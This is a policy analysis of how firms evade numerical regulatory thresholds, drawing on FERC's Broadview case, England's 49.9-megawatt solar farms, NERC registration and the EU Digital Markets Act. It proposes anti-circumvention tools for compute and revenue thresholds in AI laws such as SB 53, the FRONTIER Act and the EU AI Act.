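Since 1981, FERC had measured a plant's size by the power it sends to the grid. It dropped that approach in its first Broadview decision, objecting that the plant had been deliberately designed with a 160-megawatt array, but restored it six months later. The D.C. Circuit upheld the second decision in 2023 by deferring to FERC. The Supreme Court then abandoned *Chevron* and told the D.C. Circuit to reconsider the case. On September 9, 2025, the D.C. Circuit reached the same result without deference, holding that Congress had set a limit for the "facility" and that a facility is all of its parts working together. No party sought further review, so the ruling became final that December, according to LexBlog (2025).

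The Edison Electric Institute, which represents utilities, had accused Broadview of gaming the limit. FERC replied that the battery was a legitimate way to make a solar plant steadier. With the battery, Broadview can average about 35 to 40% of its maximum output, compared with 25 to 30% for a solar plant without one. At the midpoints of those ranges, its average output rises from 22 megawatts to 30. NorthWestern therefore has to buy about 36% more electricity from a plant whose official size hasn't changed.

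The majority has the better reading of the words, but the dissent correctly pointed out that the limit caps output at any one moment and ignores the total over a year. Unlike a limit on total training compute, a rule that made developers register computing clusters above a certain speed would have the same gap, since a developer could build a cluster just below that speed and run it for twice as long.

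Broadview also shows how the two kinds of avoidance can combine. The dissent describes Broadview as one of four similar projects in a complex that could deliver 620 megawatts. FERC assessed it alone because it was more than a mile from the others.

### Solar farms of 49.9 megawatts

Until the end of 2025, developers needed the national government's consent to build a solar farm of more than 50 megawatts in England. Smaller farms needed only the local council's permission. The national process was designed for major infrastructure and usually took longer and cost more, so many developers proposed farms of 49.9 megawatts.

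Most developers stayed under the threshold by building less. A developer with room for 70 megawatts who stopped at 49.9 gave up 29% of the power the site could have produced. Developers' willingness to give up that much suggests that they expected the national process to be very expensive. Neighbors ended up with smaller solar farms, but the country also produced less clean electricity, which the government was trying to increase.

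The government concluded that the threshold was distorting the market. It first proposed raising the limit for solar to 150 megawatts, then settled on 100, which took effect on December 31, 2025. The developer with the 70-megawatt site can now use all of it. A developer with room for 120 megawatts now has a reason to stop at 99.9, though doing so would give up only 17% of its output. Raising a threshold helps the firms that were bunched below the old one but gives larger firms a reason to stay below the new one.

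England also had to decide, as in the Broadview case, whether to measure a solar farm by its panels or its inverters. Developers often install more panels than their inverters can handle at noon, because the extra panels help on dull days. Since January 2024, national policy has measured a solar farm by the combined capacity of its inverters, so a 49.9-megawatt farm may have panels rated well above 50 megawatts. As in Montana, a developer that knows which component determines a farm's official size can enlarge the others.

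### Small plants that failed together

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which FERC supervises, is the self-regulatory organization for the electric grid. Companies that own large enough power plants must register with NERC and follow its reliability standards. For wind, solar and battery plants, the threshold was a combined capacity of more than 75 megavolt-amperes (MVA), which for these plants is roughly 75 megawatts.

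NERC's threshold made sense when only a large plant could disturb the grid. But software controls the inverters in solar and wind plants, and similar settings can make many of them respond to a fault in the same way. In August 2016, a wildfire in Southern California caused faults on transmission lines, and solar plants across the region cut their output by nearly 1,200 megawatts. Faults near Odessa, Texas, reduced solar output by more than 1,100 megawatts in May 2021 and about 1,700 in June 2022. FERC counted at least twelve such events between 2016 and 2022.

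Twenty 50 MVA plants can together lose 1,000 megawatts of output even though none of them has to register. Some of the plants that failed were large and already registered, so registration did not guarantee reliable operation. But NERC could require the registered owners to correct their settings.

FERC had added individual companies before. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FERC Reaffirms That Wind Farm Tie-Lines Can Be Subject to Transmission Reliability* (2011) describes how FERC upheld extra reliability duties for the owners of two wind farms, Cedar Creek and Milford, because of the lines connecting them to the grid. FERC stressed that its analysis applied only to those two. Handling hundreds of small plants this way would have taken far too long.

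In November 2022 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) to find and register the owners of smaller inverter-based plants that together have a material effect on the grid. The new threshold, which FERC approved in June 2024, is 20 MVA for plants connected at 60 kilovolts or more. NERC had until May 2026 to finish registering them.

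Owners may have had reasons other than avoiding NERC for keeping their plants under 75 MVA. Florida Power & Light has built dozens of 74.5-megawatt solar plants, but Florida law requires a longer state approval process starting at 75 megawatts, which is enough to explain their size. Other plants are small because the land or the local power line can't support a larger one. When several laws use similar figures, a cluster of plants below one of them doesn't show which law caused it.

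NERC's gap would have existed even if no owner had sized a plant to stay below the threshold, because the danger came from many small plants with the same weakness. Similarly, if fifty companies build products on one downloadable model, a flaw in that model may affect all fifty, even though none of them has trained a model near a compute threshold.

### Staying inside a benefit or outside a duty

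Energy developers split their projects to stay eligible for PURPA's benefits, whereas an AI company would split its work to avoid a legal duty. To get those benefits, a developer has to certify its plant and list any affiliated plants within 10 miles, and it risks losing its status if it conceals one. An AI company that considers itself below a threshold normally files nothing, so the supervisor may not know to investigate. NERC had the same problem with small plants and had to search for their owners, although utilities at least know what is connected to their lines.

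PURPA also gives utilities a reason to investigate projects, because they have to pay for the power, and they can measure the distance between two turbines on a map. NorthWestern, a utility, fought both Beaver Creek and Broadview. AI companies covered by oversight rules would have some reason to report a competitor that evades them, but they can't see how it trained its models.

The consequences of losing also differ. A PURPA developer that loses its qualifying status may lose the contract that pays for the plant, so it has good reason to avoid doubtful cases. An AI company that loses an argument about coverage may only have to meet the obligations it would have had anyway.

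In the earlier example, a company could avoid $40 million a year in compliance costs by spending $15 million on a split. If a vague standard gave the supervisor a 30% chance of successfully challenging the split, and losing meant only paying for the year's compliance, the split would have an expected cost of $27 million and the company would go ahead. Adding a $50 million penalty for losing would raise the expected cost to $42 million, slightly more than the cost of complying. FERC could discourage splitting by making the outcome uncertain because the developer's whole contract was at stake. An AI supervisor that copied the uncertainty without the penalty would discourage much less splitting.

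## Writing and updating a threshold that resists evasion

A firm near a threshold will usually choose the cheapest way to stay below it, so a drafter has to block the cheap methods without covering many harmless developers. The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), a competition law for large online platforms, combines several tools for this. The act calls these platforms "gatekeepers" and presumes that a company is one if it passes numerical tests of size, users and duration. Its purpose is fair competition rather than safety, but a company near its thresholds has much the same reason to stay below them as an AI developer has.

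### Joining triggers with "or"

Anthropic's proposal already joins its revenue and spending tests with "or", so a firm can't escape by failing only the cheaper one.

Unlike the FRONTIER Act and the state laws, the Digital Markets Act uses a company's market value as a trigger. A platform passes the size test if it had EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last financial year. A similar test could cover Dogwood, the hypothetical laboratory that spends billions and sells almost nothing. If investors valued Dogwood at $30 billion and the legal threshold were $10 billion, Dogwood would be covered even with no revenue, and it would be unlikely to seek a lower valuation to avoid coverage. The drawback is that valuations rise with enthusiasm for AI, so the test would sometimes cover start-ups that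 had built nothing dangerous.

The act joins its user test to the others with "and", so a platform must also have at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU. A user minimum suits a competition law, since a service with few users has little power as a gatekeeper, but it would be a mistake in an AI law, because a model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it.

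### Adding companies and models together

Aggregation stops a group from dividing its revenue or compute among several companies or models. SB 53, New York's law and the FRONTIER Act add affiliates' revenue together, but their definitions of an affiliate leave gaps. The Digital Markets Act treats all companies linked by direct or indirect control as one undertaking and defines control as the possibility of exercising decisive influence. That wording covers a parent company that directly owns a laboratory, which the FRONTIER Act's definition may miss.

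None of the three American texts adds together the compute of models trained side by side. A legislature could require a group to add up the compute of all models that it trained within 12 months and sells as one product, counting any shared training once. This rule would cover Fir, the hypothetical developer with three models behind one router. It would also cover some harmless office programs, so their makers would need a way to get an exemption.

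For distilled models, Pistillo and Villalobos suggest multiplying the training compute by up to ten to account for the compute a developer saves by reusing another model. Ginkgo's student model was trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, so it could count as 5 × 10^25, which is above the European threshold but below the American one. A refund chatbot trained with 10^21 FLOP would count as 10^22 at most, far below both. Adding the teacher's whole training run instead would put the chatbot over at least one threshold.

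The multiplier is hard to choose. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and trains it further, saves between 20% and 76% of the compute. A model that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP would then count as anywhere from 7.5 × 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^26, and the American threshold lies within that range. Whatever figure a legislature chose, developers would have reason to prefer techniques whose real savings exceeded it.

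### Longer look-back periods

How well a longer look-back period works depends on whether the law adds up the years or tests each one separately. The FRONTIER Act adds up 36 months. The Digital Markets Act requires a platform to exceed its user thresholds in each of the last three financial years.

Suppose a developer's revenue is $100 million in its first year, $900 million in its second and $3 billion in its third. A law that applied to firms with more than $1.5 billion in revenue over three years would cover this developer during its third year. A law that required more than $500 million in each of three years would not cover it until the end of its fourth. A firm could also evade the year-by-year test by holding its revenue to $499 million in one year, which would exempt it for as long as that year remained in the three-year window. An AI law should use the three-year total, even if a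 firm whose business has collapsed stays covered for a while.

### Keeping a firm covered after it shrinks

Under the Digital Markets Act, a gatekeeper whose numbers fall stays covered until the Commission decides otherwise. The Commission must review each gatekeeper at least every three years, and these reviews have "no suspending effect" on the gatekeeper's duties. Firms do leave coverage through such decisions. For example, the Council of the European Union records that the Commission removed Marketplace, Facebook's service for buying and selling goods, from its list of supervised services.

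This order of events stops a firm from escaping coverage by shedding a subsidiary shortly before the measuring date. It also keeps a firm that has honestly shrunk covered for several more months. For AI, coverage would also have to follow a model to its buyer. The Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers to tell the Commission about planned mergers and acquisitions in the digital sector, even those too small for merger review. An AI law could require similar notice before a covered developer sold a model or licensed it exclusively, and could transfer the developer's duties to the buyer.

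### Article 13 of the Digital Markets Act

Article 13 is a good model for an anti-circumvention clause because it is short and deals directly with thresholds. It forbids a company to "segment, divide, subdivide, fragment or split" its services to get around the numerical tests, whether "through contractual, commercial, technical or any other means".

The next sentence, which is probably more important, provides that no such practice prevents the Commission from designating the company as a gatekeeper. If a company split a messaging service with 60 million European users into two services with 30 million each, the Commission could still treat them as one. The company would have paid for the split and still have a gatekeeper's obligations, so it would have little reason to try.

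Article 13 also lets the Commission demand any information it considers necessary once it suspects a split. Without this power, a regulator might never collect enough evidence against a firm that files nothing.

The phrase "in order to" weakens the ban by making it depend on the company's purpose, which is hard to prove. But the European Commission can also designate a platform that misses the numerical tests if it fits the act's general description of a gatekeeper, without having to prove purpose.

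An AI version might read: "A developer must not divide a training run, a model, a product or a company to stay below a threshold. The supervisor may apply the threshold as if the division had not taken place." To make purpose easier to establish, the law could presume it when one developer trained the parts within 12 months, sells them together, and would be over the threshold if they were combined. The developer could rebut the presumption by showing that it would have made the same choice with no threshold. Fir would have to show this. The rule would not apply to Alder, which trained a smaller model, or Cedar, which found a cheaper method, because neither divided anything.

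Such a clause would still miss a good deal. Article 13 binds one undertaking at a time, so it would not reach Ironwood and Juniper, the laboratory and the sales company, if they had separate owners. A drafter could extend the clause to agreements between unrelated companies. Distillation is harder to address because it doesn't involve dividing anything, and nearly every developer has a good commercial reason to do it.

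The two articles on classifying models in the EU's AI Act contain no equivalent of Article 13. In the United States, Thomas would let the supervisor designate entrants "plainly structured to evade the rules". The word "plainly" protects honest firms, but it would also exclude most doubtful cases.

### Notification, rebuttal and designation in the AI Act

The AI Act relies on procedure instead. The European Commission's *Article 51* classifies a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that a model has those capabilities. Compute is therefore evidence of risk, and either the developer or the Commission can produce better evidence.

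The procedure in the European Commission's *Article 52* begins with the developer's notice, which is due within two weeks. The two weeks can start before training does because developers allocate compute in advance, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, which reproduces part of the act's preamble. If a developer commits in January to a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP that will finish in July, its notice is due in January.

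The developer can attach arguments that its model, "exceptionally", doesn't pose systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), these arguments must rest on what the model can do. If the Commission isn't persuaded, it rejects them and the model stays classified as posing systemic risk.

A rebuttable presumption doesn't stop evasion by itself. It makes a low threshold affordable, and a low threshold is harder to get under. Suppose a legislature lowers its line and brings in 50 more models, of which five are dangerous. If compliance costs $40 million a year for each, the developers of the 45 harmless models will spend $1.8 billion a year for nothing. If they can instead escape with $2 million of testing each, the waste falls to $90 million, paid once. (All these figures are invented.)

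A developer seeking an exemption has a reason to run weak tests on its model, so the Commission should accept a rebuttal only after running its own tests, or at least repeating the developer's.

If the Commission learns of a model with systemic risk that nobody has reported, it can designate the model. It can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a scientific panel. The criteria are in an annex to the act and, according to Bommasani and colleagues, include the number of parameters, the size of the training data, the cost, time and energy of training, test results, and the number of users. A distilled model with modest compute could therefore qualify if its test results were alarming.

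A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation, but only after six months and with new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk. Customers and rivals may notice if a model they know to be powerful isn't on it.

The Commission can back this up with its new powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Losing the European market might deter a small developer that faced the $40 million compliance bill in the earlier example, even if a €15 million fine did not.

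Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission to answer a rebuttal, but the Digital Markets Act does. When Apple notified the Commission in November 2025 that Apple Ads and Apple Maps had met the act's thresholds, it argued that neither was an important gateway between businesses and customers. The Commission then had 45 working days to decide whether the arguments justified a market investigation. The Commission can reject arguments that don't "manifestly call into question" the presumption, and it should try to finish any investigation of a rebuttal within five months.

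Designating a platform that falls below the numerical thresholds takes longer. The Commission aims to finish within 12 months, and the company then has six more months to comply, which would be too slow for most AI models. But if the company persistently refuses to cooperate with the investigation, the act lets the Commission designate it on the facts available. An AI law could copy this rule so that developers couldn't avoid designation by withholding their training records.

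### Short reports from firms below the line

Every tool that relies on the supervisor's judgment fails if the supervisor has never heard of the firm. A law could solve this by setting a lower threshold for reporting. For example, if full duties began at 10^26 FLOP, the law could require any developer with a model above 10^25 FLOP to file one short form a year. The form would list the compute used for each model, the models it was built or distilled from, the developer's main owners, and any company with an exclusive license to sell the developer's models.

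Fir would have to list its three models, and the supervisor could add up the figures. Ironwood would have to name Juniper. A false answer would be an offense, and the supervisor could prove it from the company's records without showing why the company had arranged its business as it did.

The Centre for the Governance of AI forecasts no more than about 300 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, so even a small office could read the forms. A laboratory that distilled a rival's model with very little compute would fall below the reporting threshold, and if it did file, it would have a strong reason to lie about which model it had distilled.

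California's SB 53 does only part of this. It gives light duties to frontier developers below its revenue threshold, but it doesn't require a yearly count from developers below its compute threshold.

### Who may move the line

Any numerical threshold in an AI law will soon be out of date, so the power to change it matters as much as its initial value.

| Instrument | Who would change the threshold | Direction | Timing |
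|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | A Commerce Department official | Up only | Review at least every two years |
| SB 53 | The legislature, on a state department's advice | Either | Advice every year |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Either | When technical progress makes it necessary |
| Anthropic's proposal | A government agency would review the criteria | Not specified | At least every year |
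| Thomas's proposal | The supervisor, with advice from the SRO | Not specified | No fixed interval |

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, gives an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security the power to adjust its thresholds. The official must set each threshold so that it covers all developers whose work presents catastrophic risk and no others, taking account of better algorithms and hardware. But better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold, and the official may only raise it. An official who found a dangerous model below the threshold would have to ask Congress to lower it.

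An increase may also be hard to undo. If one Under Secretary raised the threshold to 10^27 FLOP, a successor might argue that repealing the increase isn't the same as lowering the threshold, but the bill doesn't settle the point. Changes would take effect at least 180 days after publication. Such a delay gives newly covered firms time to prepare when a threshold falls, but because this one can only rise, the delay just keeps some firms under duties that the official has already found unnecessary.

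One argument for the one-way rule is that it guarantees small developers that no official will extend the law to them, and the sponsors may have needed that guarantee to win votes. The bill could still change. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported in August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models.

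California's Department of Technology must assess the definitions every year and recommend changes, but elected legislators make the decision. This protects firms from a hostile official, although a bill takes months and opponents can block it. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that there is "no guarantee the thresholds will keep pace" with training techniques.

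The European Commission can amend the AI Act's threshold and add benchmarks through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. By September 2026 it had not changed the figure, more than a year after MLex reported that it would brief governments on doing so. According to LexisNexis, it also gave the criteria for systemic risk a low priority for 2026. A power to update the threshold doesn't help if the agency doesn't use it, so a law could require the agency to publish a decision every year, with reasons, even if it decides to leave the number alone.

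Bommasani and colleagues add that a supervisor should be able to replace the metric, not just change its value. Thomas would have the supervisor eventually replace the 10^26 FLOP threshold with a capability test, and Anthropic also expects a capability threshold may make sense later. The FRONTIER Act's updating clause allows only new figures for compute, revenue and spending.

Pistillo and Villalobos quote a May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 that covered any model likely to perform as well as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP "in 2024", judged by common benchmarks. As methods improved, the compute needed to qualify would have fallen without any official changing the threshold. The clause would have covered Cedar. But developers would have had to predict their models' benchmark scores before training, and benchmarks become less informative as models learn to solve them. Legislators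 replaced the clause with fixed figures that a state agency could have updated from 2027.

### What incumbents want from the line

Thomas observes that membership of an SRO determines who pays for compliance and who votes on the rules, so existing members have an interest in where the boundary falls. That interest can lead them to favor a wider or a narrower boundary.

A large developer may want the threshold set too low, because compliance would burden its smaller rivals more. If compliance costs $40 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 10% for one that earns $400 million. A large developer may also want the threshold set too high, especially if that would exempt some of its own models or keep the SRO small. In an SRO with 12 members, each has a twelfth of the votes for industry governors. If a lower threshold raised membership to 60, each would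 have a sixtieth.

Thomas's design separates the duty to obey from the right to vote, and an incumbent could try to exploit that by asking for a low threshold for duties and a high one for votes. To prevent this, he would have the supervisor control the threshold and the SRO only advise. He would also make sure that the criteria cover start-ups that develop new models, so that someone represents them when the SRO writes its rules.

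Governments can also favor particular firms. According to MLex, France and Germany pushed for a higher European threshold to ease the burden on local firms. An incumbent's proposal doesn't always serve its own interests in an obvious way. Anthropic suggested 10^25 FLOP, which would cover Anthropic, although most of its 2026 models reportedly took no more than 10^26. A supervisor can't judge a proposal by who made it, and would do better to ask each company which firms and models its preferred threshold would add or remove.

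### Limits on discretion

Designation and movable thresholds give officials a lot of power. A developer can check its compute against a fixed number, but it can't be sure how an official will judge its model, and investors may demand a higher return because of that uncertainty. An official might also designate a company that had annoyed the president, or spare one that had made generous donations. American developers already have some experience of this kind of power, since one threshold is classified and the White House has shown a framework to only a few firms.

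Thomas's own argument strengthens this worry. He points out that the president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so any supervisor will be under political control. He relies on the SRO's board for independence, yet he gives control of the threshold to the supervisor. Giving it to the incumbents instead seems worse, but leaving it with the supervisor means the safeguards must be effective.

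Anthropic's framework lists several limits on an agency's enforcement power. The agency could be required to seek remedies in court instead of imposing them itself, to act only on violations listed in the law, and to hold models of equal capability to the same standards. Developers could challenge its decisions in an expedited court review. Most of these limits would suit designation equally well. Thomas would require public comment, stated reasons and judicial review when the supervisor makes or edits rules, and a legislature could extend those requirements to coverage decisions.

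Safeguards take time, and a dangerous model may require faster action. Anthropic suggests that in cases of imminent catastrophic risk an agency could impose a provisional remedy, which would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. A designation could also be provisional. The supervisor might require a developer to submit a model for testing immediately, but impose heavier duties only after a full decision. The designation would expire unless the supervisor confirmed it within 90 days.

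To reduce uncertainty, a law could let a developer describe its plans and get a binding answer within 30 days on whether those plans would bring it under the rules. Tax authorities in many countries give binding answers of this kind. But a firm could use the answers to find out exactly how far it can go, so the supervisor should be free to withdraw an answer if the developer left out a material fact.

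It is harder to stop an agency from favoring a company by leaving it uncovered, because courts seldom force agencies to act. Article 52 allows the Commission to designate a model after an alert from the scientific panel but doesn't require it to. Requiring the Commission to answer every alert publicly, with reasons, would at least make a refusal to designate embarrassing.

### The tools against the three evasion routes

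| Tool | Splitting training | Distilling or building on another model | Restructuring the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers joined by "or" | Helps, because total spending still counts | Little help, because a cheap model can fail every test | Helps if one trigger is spending or company value |
| Aggregation | Strong if the law adds up separate models | Works for a developer's own teacher model, but rarely for an outsider's | Strong for companies under common control, useless for separate owners |
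| Longer look-back period | Helps if the law adds up compute over time | No effect | Stops a firm from delaying revenue or selling a subsidiary just before the measuring date |
| Rebuttable presumption | Indirect help, by making a lower threshold affordable | Indirect help, but a very cheap model stays below any workable line | Little effect |
| Designation | Works if the supervisor knows about all the parts | The best tool, if the supervisor can test the model | Works if the law lets the supervisor treat several companies as one |
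| Continued coverage | Keeps the developer covered when it splits its next model | Keeps the teacher's owner covered, but not an outsider | Strong if the duties follow the model to its new owner |
| Short reports below the line | Reveal models trained side by side | Reveal declared teachers and base models | Reveal owners and exclusive licenses |
| Anti-circumvention clause | Strong if the law presumes purpose from the facts | Weak, because distillation has ordinary uses | Strong within one group, weak between separate owners |
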